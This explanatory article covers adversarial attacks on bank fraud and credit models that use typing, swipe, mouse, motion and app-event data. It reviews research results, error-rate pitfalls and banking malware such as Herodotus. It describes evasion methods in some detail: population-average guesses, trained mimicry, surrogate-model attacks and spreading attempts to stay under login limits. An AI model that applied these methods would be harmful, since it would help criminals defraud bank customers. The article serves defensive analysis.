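# Adversarial attacks on financial models that use behavioural data from consumer apps

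## What do apps record about how people use them, and what do banks do with it?

Banks and lenders record how people use their apps and websites and feed those records to statistical models. Fraud models use typing, swiping and the movement of the phone to estimate whether the person in a session is the account holder. In some markets, credit models score applicants partly on how they used the app in the weeks before asking for a loan. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate attempt to make it give the wrong answer. Some attackers are criminals who have a stranger's password and need to pass for that stranger. Others are borrowers who apply under their own names and want to look less risky than they are.

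Measurements of how a person acts are called behavioural biometrics, to distinguish them from physical biometrics such as fingerprints and faces. Research on them began with keyboards and mice, according to *Touchalytics* (2012), an early touchscreen study. Experian, a credit-reporting company that sells the technology, surveyed more than 200 UK businesses for a 2024 report on fraud. A quarter of the businesses used behavioural biometrics, as did 22% of the retail banks, according to Experian's *Biometric authentication has become a powerful tool in the fight against fraud*.

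### The signals

Typing produces the simplest data. *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016) reduces each keystroke to the key's name and the times it was pressed and released. The hold time is the release time minus the press time. The gap between keys is the next key's press time minus this key's release time, and it is negative when a fast typist presses the next key before releasing this one. The precision of these measurements is limited by the clock that records them. In the competition data behind that paper, timestamps moved in steps of about 46 milliseconds (ms), compared with about 16 ms in another dataset from Windows desktops. If a typical gap lasts 180 ms, a 46 ms step obscures a good part of the difference between typists.

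Android does not let an ordinary app read key and touch data from the system keyboard, so *HMOG* (2015), a study of how people hold and tap their phones, had to use its own look-alike keyboard. A bank's app can still measure when text changes in its own fields or display its own PIN pad.

An app receives a swipe as a series of points, each with coordinates, a time and, on many phones, a pressure and a contact area. Software uses these to calculate the stroke's speed, direction and curvature. *Continuous User Authentication Using Machine Learning and Multi-Finger Mobile Touch Dynamics* (2022) cites earlier work in which pressure was the most useful feature for telling users apart. But Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) point out in *FETA* that pressure and area readings have different ranges on different phone models, and that screens sample touches at different rates. The same thumb therefore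 produces different readings on a new phone.

On a computer, the counterpart of touch data is the path of the mouse, recorded as a series of timed pointer positions. A mouse produces data continuously, whereas a touchscreen has no visible pointer and produces data only on contact. *Touchalytics* suggests that touch data may be less random as a result, because every touch goes with an intended action. Researchers disagree on whether mouse data alone can secure an account. *Touchalytics* cites some studies that found the data too unreliable and others that reported high accuracy. *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics* (2018) cites an error rate of 5.32% and accepts the method only as an addition to more secure biometrics.

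Motion sensors work whether or not anyone touches the screen. The accelerometer measures acceleration, the gyroscope measures rotation, and the magnetometer measures the phone's orientation in the earth's magnetic field. *HMOG* sampled all three 100 times a second from 100 people as they typed, which comes to 900 numbers a second per person if each sensor reports on three axes. Ten seconds of data may be enough to be useful. *Data-driven behavioural biometrics for continuous and adaptive user verification* (Verma, Moghaddam and Anwar, 2021) used ten-second samples from phones and smartwatches, recorded during 18 activities that included climbing stairs, folding clothes and eating pasta.

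App event data are time-stamped logs of what a user does in an app, such as opening screens, tapping buttons, and starting and abandoning forms. *Leveraging Financial Mobile App Interaction Data for Credit Risk and First-Party Fraud* (Bal, 2025), by a data scientist at the digital bank Revolut, describes how a lender turns these logs into model inputs. The raw log covers up to 45 days before a credit application, excluding the application date. Bal keeps only events from the accounts, product and credit screens, groups them into sessions that end with a logout, a closed app or a period of inactivity, and computes more than 250 features. These include the usual interval between sessions, the share of sessions in the evening or at night, sudden bursts of activity, changes of device, and how soon after starting an application a person abandons it. A selection procedure then keeps between 10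 and 15 of the features.

Phone usage records include information from outside the bank's own app, such as which handset a person owns, how often they replace it, and their in-app purchases and subscription payments. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) proposes that lenders collect phone metadata and shopping frequency through a single request to the borrower's handset. Its borrowers are synthetic, so it illustrates what a lender might ask for but isn't evidence of what works. Some lenders use more private information. Kenya's Hustler Fund, a government loan scheme, once scored applicants partly on sports betting but later removed that feature, according to a participant in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya.

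Hold times, swipes, mouse paths and phone motion can identify a person, or at least help to, because they come from motor habits that differ between people and stay fairly steady in each person. App event data and phone usage records describe habits that many people share, such as opening a banking app at midnight and giving up on a loan form. These habits may help a lender rank customers by risk, but they can't distinguish between customers who share them.

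The use of a signal matters as much as its source. Typing speed, for example, can help to recognise a customer or show that no human is typing. Vendors make a similar distinction in their marketing, but do not always keep to it. Experian's *Real-time insights for frictionless protection* describes "behavioral analytics" as anonymised data about a user's intent, and reserves "behavioral biometrics" for profiles of a specific user. Yet Experian's *Protect your entire user lifecycle without sacrificing UX* advertises that the same product line records users' "unique data entry patterns" with their login credentials and compares later sessions with them, which is behavioural biometrics by Experian's own definition.

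### One session, from the phone to the decision

The product is NeuroID, from a Montana company of the same name founded in 2014. Experian added the software to its CrossCore fraud platform in December 2023 and bought the company in August 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Experian acquires NeuroID, adding behavioral analytics to fraud prevention suite*, the software is meant to determine whether a user is a human or a bot and, if human, how familiar they are with the data they are entering. The claims about NeuroID that follow come from companies that sell it.

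The session starts when a customer opens a page or an app that contains the vendor's code. On the web this code is JavaScript, and in an app it is a software development kit (SDK) that the bank builds into its own program. Experian says that the code gathers data passively as the user types, swipes and moves the mouse. The vendor's system turns the raw events into features, such as typing speed, the transitions between fields, and whether the user pasted a value or typed it. People usually enter their own date of birth without pausing, while someone copying it from a stolen list may hesitate or paste it. For returning customers, the system can also compare the new session with a stored profile of their past behaviour. A new applicant has no such profile, so the system can only compare the session with the behaviour of people in general and of known bots.

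A model turns these features into a risk score, which the bank uses to decide how to respond. Infosys' *Fostering Payments Security with Behavioral Biometrics* (2026), a consultancy's guide for banks, gives the example of a fraudster who logs in from a new device with a stolen password and passes the usual second check. The typing rhythm, mouse movement and route through the site do not match the customer's, so the model returns a risk score of 95 out of 100. The bank asks for further proof of identity and blocks the attempt when the fraudster fails to provide it. For payments, Infosys suggests responses that vary with the risk. The bank lets a normal-looking transfer to a familiar payee through with little friction. If the amount is unusual and the entries are rushed or copied, it asks for further verification, such as a one-time code or a face scan. If the behaviour is highly abnormal and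 the device or network is suspicious, it blocks or holds the payment. NeuroID lists immediate decline and manual review among the possible responses to scripted attacks, and its product listing on FICO's *Account Defense* page mentions offering extra authentication selectively.

Infosys, which sells consulting services, still advises banks to treat the behavioural score as a probabilistic signal and combine it with other controls. That seems right. Experian credits NeuroID with a 62% cut in automatically approved fraud at a large bank, but gives no baseline or description of the trial, so a buyer can't tell how much of the cut came from the behavioural score alone.

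Credit decisions are slower. The lender already has weeks of event logs when an application arrives, and it doesn't need to act during an app session. Bal writes that Revolut feeds the score from app event data into its local credit models as an additional input alongside credit-bureau data.

### Same customer, human, or good borrower?

A model may have to answer any of three questions, and it faces a different opponent with each.

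To check whether a user is the same customer as before, a bank needs a stored profile of that customer's behaviour. This check is called authentication because it tests one claimed identity. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022), a survey, distinguishes it from identification, which means finding out who someone is among many candidates. Banks mostly need authentication, which is easier, because the login already specifies the customer. The attacker is someone else, usually with the right password, and the natural method is an impersonation attack, which means producing behaviour that the system accepts as a particular customer's.

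Checking whether a user is human requires no individual profile, only knowledge of how people in general differ from software. The opponent is whoever runs the software. This check used to be nearly the same as checking for fraud, but it is less so now that customers can use AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate apps or websites and complete tasks.

When a model predicts whether someone will repay a loan, that person's identity may not be in doubt. The opponent is the applicant, who may be committing first-party fraud, which here means borrowing in one's own name with no intention of repaying. Or the applicant may fully intend to repay and only change some habits to get a better decision, which economists call strategic manipulation. The model does not measure intention directly. Bal labels a loan "no intent to pay" if it is 90 or more days overdue within four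 months, so a borrower who lost a job in the second month can end up in the same class as a fraudster. The label also arrives months after the decision, whereas an account holder who finds money missing may complain the same day.

Banks have begun to answer several of these questions with one model. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries. The events include payments, trades, messages and movements through the app. During training, random parts of the events are hidden and the model learns to fill them in, much as a language model can learn from sentences with missing words. The trained model produces a numerical summary of a customer's history, which one small additional model can use to predict default and another to detect fraud. In August 2026 Revolut announced that,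 on historical data, the system was 2.3 times as accurate as older methods at identifying default risk and caught 65% more fraud. Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative gains, saying that absolute figures are commercially sensitive. The default and fraud predictions now draw on the same app behaviour, so a person who changes it to influence one may also shift the other.

### Measuring mistakes

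Suppose that a customer's stored profile holds a single number, the average gap between keys. Over many sessions its mean is 180 ms and its standard deviation, the usual size of the variation around the mean, is 30 ms. A new session comes in at 240 ms. Its distance from the profile is

(240 − 180) / 30 = 2 standard deviations.

Whether that is too far depends on the bank's threshold, and every threshold produces errors. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine sessions that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostor sessions that it accepts. To calculate both rates, this example assumes that impostors type more slowly, with a mean of 240 ms and the same spread, and that both groups' times follow a bell curve. It also assumes that the bank rejects only sessions slower than its threshold.

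| Slowest average gap the bank accepts | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 195 ms | 31% | 7% |
| 210 ms | 16% | 16% |
| 225 ms | 7% | 31% |
| 240 ms | 2% | 50% |

At 210 ms, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 16%. This shared value is the equal error rate, which most studies quote because it summarises the whole table in one number. Banks don't have to operate at that point, and when fraud is rare, even a low false rejection rate can produce far more false alarms than detected frauds.

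A real system uses many features. Four independent features, each as informative as this one, would cut the equal error rate in the example from 16% to about 2%. The actual gain is smaller because real features are correlated. Someone with short gaps, for example, often has short hold times too. Combining several swipes before deciding also lowers the error rate, but as Georgiev and colleagues note, it lets an intruder use the account until those swipes have been collected.

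Published equal error rates depend partly on how the test was designed. Georgiev and colleagues reviewed 30 touchscreen studies, typically with about 40 participants and two recording sessions, and found claimed rates in the literature ranging from 0% to 22.1%. They then recorded 515 people over 31 days to see how much test design could explain such a spread. Mixing phone models in one test shifted the rate by 3.2 to 5.8 percentage points, plausibly because a classifier can then partly recognise the handset. Training on swipes picked at random from a user's whole history, including later sessions, shifted it by 3.8 points. Including the supposed attacker's swipes in the training data, as 80% of the reviewed studies did, shifted it by 2.55 points. In a common set-up, such choices together moved the result by 8.9 points. The "attackers" in these tests were other participants swiping in their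 ordinary way, so the rates measure the chance of confusing two strangers and give little indication of how well a model would detect someone trying to pass for the customer.

Profiles also become less accurate as they age. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) tested four scoring methods on people who typed the same passwords over eight weeks. Depending on the method, the equal error rate was between 58% and 75% higher with a seven-week-old profile than with one from the same week. A rise of that size would take the 16% rate in the example to between 25% and 28%. Banks therefore have good reason to keep updating profiles from recent sessions, but each update could add somebody else's behaviour to the profile.

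Credit models need a different measure because lenders use them to rank applicants, not to reject impostors. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, no better than chance, to 100%, a perfect ranking. If a model gives the defaulter the worse score in 70% of random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, its Gini is 2 × 70% − 100% = 40%. Bal reports a Gini of 36–45% for predicting early repayment trouble from app event data alone. A participant in *Risk, Data, Alignment* said a decent model for new applicants has a Gini of 0.3 (30%) or more, and a good "behavioral" model has 0.6. In credit scoring, "behavioral" usually refers to how existing borrowers have handled their accounts, not to how they type or swipe.

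### Where an attack can enter

On the way from a finger to a decision, an attacker can interfere at four points.

The earliest point of attack is the behaviour itself. A person or a program imitates the victim's typing rhythm, or a borrower stops opening the app at night. The data from the phone is accurate, and every later stage works as designed.

Criminals may run the bank's app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, or hook the app, intercepting its internal calls so that they return false values. Experian lists both among the warning signs that NeuroID looks for. In a device takeover, the phone is genuine and belongs to the victim, but malware lets somebody else control it remotely.

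The third point of attack is the data given to the model, after raw events have been converted into features. Here the attacker works backwards from the model to find a change in the inputs that will alter its output. The last point is the data that the model learns from, or that the bank uses to build a customer's stored profile.

Machine learning research has standard names for what happens at the last two points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy whose current edition dates from March 2025. Evasion is an attack on a model already in use, in which the attacker modifies an input, often only slightly, so that the model assigns it to a class the attacker has chosen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the examples or interferes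 with the model itself. A surrogate, or substitute, model is one that the attacker trains to stand in for a target they can't inspect. The attacker works out an evasion against the surrogate and then tries it on the target. Such attacks often carry over, because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

The taxonomy leaves conventional computer intrusion, which includes most device takeovers, to other frameworks. This division is awkward for banks because a thief who remotely controls a customer's phone may never need to know that a model exists.

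Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, and this case is used mainly for worst-case testing. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see either a score or only the final decision. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses, and Vassilev and colleagues single out that assumption as important in finance.

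Someone attacking a bank usually starts with close to black-box access, but has a few advantages. The code that collects the data runs on the user's own device, so a skilled person can study what it gathers. Vendors advertise the signals they look for, and anyone can read in Bal's paper that irregular sessions and frequent device changes tend to raise the estimated risk. The model's weights, its threshold, the score and the victim's stored profile normally stay on the bank's or vendor's servers. In banking, a sudden request for a face scan can still hint at the outcome of a check, so Verma and colleagues go too far when they argue that an attacker would not even learn the outcome if the model were on a remote server. The hint is ambiguous, though, because the amount, the payee or the network may have triggered the request.

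Attackers also get few attempts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to a model. That many queries are easy to send to an online image classifier but would stand out at a bank. NeuroID counts the sessions and user names associated with each device, and Bal lists repeated loan applications in quick succession as a warning sign.

An attacker can make fewer queries to the target model by training a surrogate model on other people's data, some of which is freely available. Belman, Wang and colleagues (2019) released typing, walking and swiping data from 117 people, including about 3.5 million keystroke events, in *Insights from BB-MAS*. A surrogate can learn from such data how people in general type and swipe, but not how a particular customer does.

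## Can an attacker copy the way a customer types, swipes or moves?

In the laboratory, attackers can often copy these behaviours. Researchers who knew a password but had never seen its owner type got past typing checks for a large share of users within ten tries. People who practised with recordings of a victim often did better. But these attacks were mostly on academic models trained on volunteers, not on a bank's system. A bank can combine behaviour with other evidence and cut off someone who keeps failing, so its real losses could be much lower than the success rates below suggest.

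All of these attackers have to match one particular customer. Malware that types at random intervals and AI agents that move a mouse like a person have an easier task, because they only need to resemble people in general.

### With no data on the victim

Many people type the same password in much the same way, so an attacker can try the most common rhythms first. *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* (Habib, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this attack, called MasterKey, from 2011. It averaged the typing of more than 3,000 people, used the average as its first guess and then moved away from it in steps. The first guess worked against roughly 5% to 30% of users. Later guesses added fewer successes because they stayed too close to the average.

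Negi, Sharma and colleagues, in *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (2018), looked for a better order of guesses. Their attacker has a leaked user name and password for a bank that also checks typing rhythm. In the targeted version, the attacker pays crowdworkers to type that password. The first guess is again the average. If it fails, the attacker picks one of the crowdworkers' samples at random, weighting each by the square of its distance from the nearest failed guess, so a sample 60 ms away is four times as likely to be picked as one 30 ms away. The guesses soon cover the main typing styles in the population, and one of them may be close to the victim's.

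Collecting samples for every leaked password would be expensive, so the team also built an untargeted version of the attack, which can use one database of key-pair timings for any password. To attack "mustang", they had people type words such as "mutter" and "mumble", which share the pair "mu", and did the same for the other pairs. They used these timings to generate 20,000 artificial typings of the password.

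They tested both versions on data from nearly 600 crowdworkers, who typed five common passwords 100 times each. The table gives results for four of their nine detectors. Each attack figure is the share of users for whom the detector accepted at least one guess.

| Detector | Learns from | Equal error rate | Targeted, 1 try | Targeted, 10 tries | Targeted, 50 tries | Untargeted, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
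| Distance from the customer's average | Customer only | 9.7% | 27% | 52% | 84% | 37% |
| Gaussian mixture (a statistical model of the customer's timings) | Customer only | 13.5% | 32% | 63% | 90% | 53% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Customer and strangers | 6.7% | 2% | 41% | 78% | 31% |
| Neural network | Customer and strangers | 9.1% | 1% | 49% | 87% | 54% |

Negi and colleagues summarise the ten-try results as 40–70% of users for the targeted attack and 30–50% for the untargeted one.

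A detector trained only on the customer's own typing is easy to fool with an average typing rhythm. The attacker's first guess works two to three times as often as the equal error rate would suggest. Detectors also trained on strangers typing the same password reject the average rhythm almost every time. But Negi and colleagues call this second case idealised, and a bank seldom has recordings of strangers typing each customer's password.

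Part of the ten-try figure comes from the number of tries, not from the choice of guesses. At a false acceptance rate of 6.7%, ten independent tries would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ = 50%,

which is more than the 41% that the targeted attack achieved against the random forest. Real tries are not independent, since some customers are easy to match and others nearly impossible, so ten ordinary impostors would do worse than 50%. Even so, a bank that tolerates repeated failures can't rely on a low error rate per session. Negi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could spread the tries over several weeks to stay under a login limit.

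Stricter thresholds offer limited protection. The targeted attack got past the detector that measures distance from the customer's average for nearly half of the users within ten tries, even when the threshold was so strict that the detector rejected half of the customer's own attempts.

Habib and colleagues improved the first guess by finding where many people's behaviour overlaps. Their program sorts the population into clusters, calculates the range of each person's behaviour on every feature, and finds where the ranges intersect. The first guess comes from the middle of the most promising overlap, which may be far from the population average. The team learned these regions from half of the people in each of five public datasets, covering touch, typing, mouse movement, walking and voice, and attacked the other half. On average, the first guess succeeded against 37% of victims, compared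 with 19% for the next-best attack. By the tenth guess, the figures were 77% and 60%.

Success varied widely by type of behaviour. Against a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the first guess beat 92% of the mouse profiles, 43% of the touch profiles, 31% of the walking profiles and 14% of the typing profiles. But the mouse and touch models were weak even without an attack, with equal error rates of 29% and 23%, partly because the team judged each sample by itself. *Touchalytics* reached 4% by combining eight swipes. The typing model is a fairer test because its equal error rate was 7%, and the attack needed five tries to get past half of its users.

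Swipes are harder to fake than keystrokes. Negi and colleagues ran the targeted attack on the swipes of 98 people and got past a random forest for 3% of them on the first try, 42% within ten tries and 79% within fifty. However, they fed calculated values such as speed and pressure straight into the model. On a real phone, somebody has to touch the screen or falsify the sensor readings, and they say a simple script can't do this. In 2013, Serwadda and Phoha programmed a Lego robot to swipe the screen like a typical person, and Habib and colleagues report that its swipes increased the equal error rate several times over. A robot would be no use to a thief working remotely through an app.

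### With recordings of the victim

An attacker who has watched a victim or stolen recordings of their behaviour can practise copying it. In a 2013 study of typing on physical keyboards, Tey and colleagues gave 84 people on-screen feedback on how closely they matched a victim's rhythm. The best 14 passed the typing check 99% of the time. That figure excludes the 70 weaker mimics, but a criminal group would presumably also use its best people.

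In 2016, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel built an app that trained 32 participants to mimic a victim's touch behaviour on a phone, and the participants succeeded 86% of the time. In 2018 the same researchers used augmented reality to guide attackers as they typed on a phone's virtual keyboard, and the attackers succeeded 87% of the time. A similar set-up for touch had a 99% success rate in 2020. These figures come from a summary by Habib and colleagues, whose team includes Khan and Hengartner. Walking is harder to copy. In an older experiment in the same summary, 13 people tried to walk like four victims, making 15 attempts per victim, and succeeded 42% of the time on average.

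An attacker has to practise imitating each victim, so mimicry suits one valuable account better than a list of thousands, but software removes that limit. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, assumed that malware on the victim's computer records mouse movements but can't see the bank's model or its decisions. They used two public datasets, one of 10 people and one of 23, and tested two authentication models, a support vector machine and a neural network, with equal error rates between 13% and 29%.

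In the imitation attack, a second neural network learns to predict the next point of the victim's mouse path from the earlier points, then generates new paths on its own. On the smaller dataset, the defending neural network accepted 55–69% of these paths and the support vector machine accepted 38–54%. On the larger one, both accepted about 40%. These figures are shares of generated paths, while the typing results are shares of users beaten within a given number of tries, so the two can't be compared directly.

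A much cruder method sometimes worked as well as the imitation network. Tan and colleagues counted how often the victim made each kind of small movement, drew movements at random in the same proportions, and strung them together. On the smaller dataset, the support vector machine accepted 62% of the resulting paths, a higher share than for the network's paths. Imitation is also limited because a model will accept even a perfect copy only as often as it accepts the victim.

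In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack*, Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola (2022) trained two networks against each other, one to produce fake keystrokes and the other to tell them from the victim's real ones. An outside checker compared 20 generated sequences with 20 real ones and classified about 95% as coming from the same person. This result rests on a single victim and a checker trained on only 25 people. The team also stopped training once the detecting network could correctly classify more than 85% of both real and fake samples, so that network could still recognise most of the fakes. A bank that checks both whether the typist matches the customer and whether the typing is fake would be harder to fool, though it would not have the attacker's fakes to train a detector on.

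Generated data can also fail to fool a model. Huang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models and Adversarial Attacks on Accelerometer-Based Gesture Authentication*, asked 46 people to write a signature in the air with an iPhone, 50 times each. They trained a generator on the phones' acceleration data, and their model recognised the fakes almost perfectly. They suspect that the generator was at fault, because its signatures looked much alike while real ones varied widely. The failure of one weak attack is little evidence that air signatures are safe, and few banks ask customers to sign this way.

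### With a guess at the model

An attacker with recordings can train a surrogate model on them. Tan and colleagues trained one to distinguish the victim's mouse paths from other people's. They then took an arbitrary path and repeatedly shifted its values by a tiny amount in the direction that most increased the surrogate's confidence that the path was the victim's. The surrogate can accept the finished path even if it doesn't look like one of the victim's.

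The altered paths fooled the surrogates 85–100% of the time, but many failed against the real models, whose decision boundaries were different. When the surrogate and its target had different architectures, the target accepted 34–70% of the paths, and imitation worked better in most comparisons.

When the architectures matched, the surrogate attack did best of all. On the smaller dataset, it succeeded 92% of the time against the support vector machine and 82% against the neural network. On the larger one, it succeeded 67% and 59% of the time. But in this test, Tan and colleagues also gave the attacker data from the same group of people the target had trained on. Some of the improvement may come from that data, which a thief would seldom have for a bank's customers.

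The attack can fail often if the attacker guesses wrong about which type of model is in use. On the larger dataset, paths made for a support vector machine fooled the neural network only 22% of the time, less than the crude random method did. The attacker in this scenario gets no feedback, so they can't easily find out which guess is right. Tan and colleagues propose to exploit this by switching at random between models during a session. If one model raises unusually few alarms while another raises many, someone may have tailored the input to the first. This happened on the smaller dataset, where the attacked model raised an alarm on 8% of the altered paths and the other on 66%. But the same models also raised alarms on 30–41% of the genuine user's paths, so a bank would need much better models to use this defence.

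### Recordings from other apps and devices

Banks protect their apps and the profiles behind them, so an attacker may find it easier to record the victim elsewhere. A game can log touches on its own screens, and a website can log mouse movements. Using these recordings to copy the victim is difficult because people behave differently on different devices. A swipe is longer on a large screen, and a watch on the wrist moves differently from a phone in the pocket.

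In *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You* (2018), Eberz, Lovisotto and colleagues measured how much of this difference an attacker could correct. They recorded 30 people in two sessions, 5 to 30 days apart. The participants swiped on three phones, clicked with a mouse and a trackpad, and walked and ran with sensors on the arm, wrist, chest, hand and pocket. The study also covered heart signals and eye movements.

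Their method relies on data from other people who have used both devices. If volunteers' swipes last about 20% longer on the phone with the bank's app than on a cheaper phone, an attacker who has recorded the victim on the cheaper phone can multiply the victim's swipe durations by 1.2. The actual method fits a straight-line formula for each feature, so that the distribution of the volunteers' converted values matches that of their values on the second device as closely as possible. The team then applies the formulas to a person whose data wasn't used to fit them, and scores the remaining mismatch from 0 (the distributions coincide) to 1 (they hardly overlap).

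The average score was 0.07 for mouse movement, 0.08 for touch and 0.15 for walking, which shows that mouse and touch habits carry over between devices more predictably than a person's walk. Recordings from a different session gave nearly the same values, so data several days old was still useful. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so volunteers, so the method doesn't need many people. The scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed, which would also depend on the bank's model and threshold.

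Despite the paper's title, fitness tracker data is a poor source for copying how a phone moves in someone's pocket. It can be more useful against a system that checks the same kind of data. Biometric Update's *You can be biometrically impersonated using your Fitbit* reports that European researchers imitated people's daily activity patterns, as recorded by trackers, with 94.5% success. Those patterns are different from the few minutes of tapping and scrolling that a bank might check.

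Eberz and colleagues also found that an expensive phone was a slightly better source of data for an attack than a cheap one, because its screen takes finer measurements. Swipe duration carried over especially well between devices, and they suggest that designers drop features like this, even those that help to tell people apart. Click duration carried over badly from trackpad to mouse, because the trackpad recorded it only coarsely.

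In practice, an attacker would also have to work out which bank customer a recording belongs to and obtain that customer's password. Malware on the customer's device solves both problems, but a criminal who controls that device may have simpler options than imitating the customer's behaviour.

### When a profile leaks

A customer can quickly replace a leaked password but can't change their typing rhythm as easily, because it comes from habits they have built up over years and hardly notice. They bring the same habits to every bank, so a leaked profile of their typing could help a thief at several institutions if those institutions measure similar things.

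Changing the password would help only in part. The leaked timings would no longer fit the whole password, but the new one may share keys and pairs of keys with the old one. Negi and colleagues assembled convincing rhythms from pairs that strangers had typed in other words. Pairs typed by the victim should work at least as well, although the study did not test this. A thief may not need raw recordings either. The crude random attack on mouse users used summary counts and a typical time interval instead, and the models accepted between 26% and 62% of its paths.

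Leaked profiles become less useful as customers' behaviour changes. The typing profiles described earlier were much less accurate after seven weeks. But Eberz and colleagues point out that if a bank adapts its model to keep up with these changes, the model may also become more tolerant of old recordings.

A bank can respond to a leak by measuring different features, asking customers to type a new phrase, or giving behaviour less weight in decisions about them. It can also store profiles separately from passwords. Negi and colleagues assume that a specialist company would hold the typing data, so a thief who stole a list of passwords wouldn't also get the profiles. But one breach at such a company could expose customers of many banks, and none of the banks could issue replacements for the stolen profiles.

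### Tests that flatter the defence, and the attack

Reported error rates often make these systems look safer than they are. Georgiev and colleagues found that every published touch study they examined had at least one of six flaws. The flaws include the test-design choices described earlier and data or code that other researchers can't obtain.

Training a model on an attacker's swipes teaches it to recognise that person as an outsider, but a bank rarely has a thief's data before an attack. Some attack experiments have the same problem. The random forest that rejected 98% of first guesses had been trained on samples of the victim's password typed by people from the pool that supplied the guesses. Habib and colleagues measured their baseline error rates with impostors from the same group in the training and test data, but took their attack guesses from a separate group. The increase in errors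 under attack may therefore be partly due to testing the model on people whose data it wasn't trained on.

Picking training data from a user's whole history lets the model learn from behaviour it would not yet have seen in real use. Recording everything in one sitting has a similar effect, because mood, posture and grip hardly change. Huang and colleagues collected all 50 signatures from each person in about 20 minutes, on several iPhone models. Their model's accuracy of up to 94% may therefore partly reflect the day of recording and the handset used.

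Attack results can also be inflated. Several teams attacked models with equal error rates above 20%, and few banks would rely on such models alone. Habib and colleagues assumed that an attacker could send finished feature values to the system, know which features it uses, and see whether it accepted each attempt. Someone attacking a bank usually has less access.

### Do better checks stop the attacks?

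The evidence that newer models help is mixed. Negi and colleagues tested nine detectors and found that the neural network resisted the first guess best but was the easiest for the untargeted attack to beat within ten tries. Habib and colleagues found that deep learning resisted the first guess better than a support vector machine on touch, mouse and walking data, but worse on typing and voice. Both teams used small networks that are now several years old. A large model trained on millions of customers might draw tighter boundaries, but people who really do type alike would still be hard to tell apart.

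A bank can also detect attacks by comparing successive failed attempts. Customers who fail a typing check usually type in a similar way on the next attempt, while an attacker working through the population's typing styles jumps from one to another. Habib and colleagues built a detector that measures how far successive attempts are from each other and from the stored profile. It caught 94% of attacks on average and mistook 3% of genuine samples for attacks. It can't help customers with average habits, because the first guess often matches their profiles. An attacker can also avoid it by changing the typing style in small steps, but then needs more tries, which a simple limit on failures would catch.

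There is better evidence for combining signals. In a 2016 experiment by Stanciu and colleagues with 20 people, cited by Habib and colleagues, a population-based attack produced equal error rates of 31.5–50.6% when the system used typing alone and 0.2–14.9% when it also used the phone's motion sensors. In a 2020 study by Acar and colleagues, 34 people typed while wearing a smartwatch, and attackers who had watched videos of their victims did little better than people who made no effort to imitate them. Both studies are small, and neither covers an attacker who has full recordings of every signal and could try to reproduce them together.

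Another approach is to use a language model to check a user's identity. Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026) tried this in *LABBA*, using the way people blow on a phone. Fifty people each recorded ten five-second sessions. Software compared the sound of each blow, and the number, length and spacing of the blows, with the user's earlier recordings. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, used the resulting similarity scores to accept or reject the person and generated a short reason.

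The false rejection rate fell from 43.6% with a fixed threshold to 13.8% with the language model, but the false acceptance rate rose from 0.13% to 0.38%, so nearly three times as many impostors got in. Halim and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.38%. Judging by their error rates, though, only about 2% of the comparisons were genuine, so a system that rejected everyone would have been about 98% accurate.

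It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. The fixed threshold used only the sound of the blows, while the language model also received their number, length and spacing. A conventional classifier with the same information might have done as well. The "context" consists of comparisons with the user's own history and doesn't include the location, the payee or the background noise. Part of the system had also trained on other sessions from the same 50 people, including those who played the impostors, one of the flaws that Georgiev and colleagues identified.

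Halim and colleagues argue that blowing is hard to mimic, replay or synthesise, but they tested none of these attacks. The impostors in their study were other participants blowing in their own way.

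## What have criminals done to fool behavioural checks in banking apps?

The clearest known attempt is Herodotus, Android malware that enters text into banking apps one character at a time, with random pauses, to look more like a person typing. ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025) explains how the malware works but doesn't report how often it got past a bank's checks. Other recent malware avoids a bank's defences in other ways, such as running a second copy of the bank's app. Many scammers don't need malware because they persuade customers to make the payment themselves.

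### Taking over the customer's own phone

A bank can ask for more proof when the right password comes from an unfamiliar phone. Criminals avoid this check through device takeover, in which they control the customer's own phone remotely, so the bank recognises the device. The way the phone is used is then one of the few things that may look different.

Criminals usually exploit Android's Accessibility Service, which helps people who have difficulty using a phone. An app with permission to use this service can read the screen, tap buttons and enter text on the user's behalf. In *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* (Muncaster, 2026), the security executive Bradley Smith points out that no patch can fix this, because the feature works as designed. He was discussing ToxicPanda 2.0, malware that can steal PINs for 140 banking and cryptocurrency apps. The first version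 targeted 16 banking apps.

Zimperium (2026), a mobile security company, analysed 34 active families of mobile malware that targeted 1,243 financial brands in 90 countries. The number of brands targeted is a poor measure of how many customers lost money.

### Herodotus

Herodotus reaches the phone from outside the official app store, probably through links in text messages. Its installer bypasses a restriction that Android 13 and later versions place on Accessibility access, then opens the settings page and prompts the victim to turn the service on. The malware then shows a fake loading screen to hide that it is granting itself the other permissions it needs.

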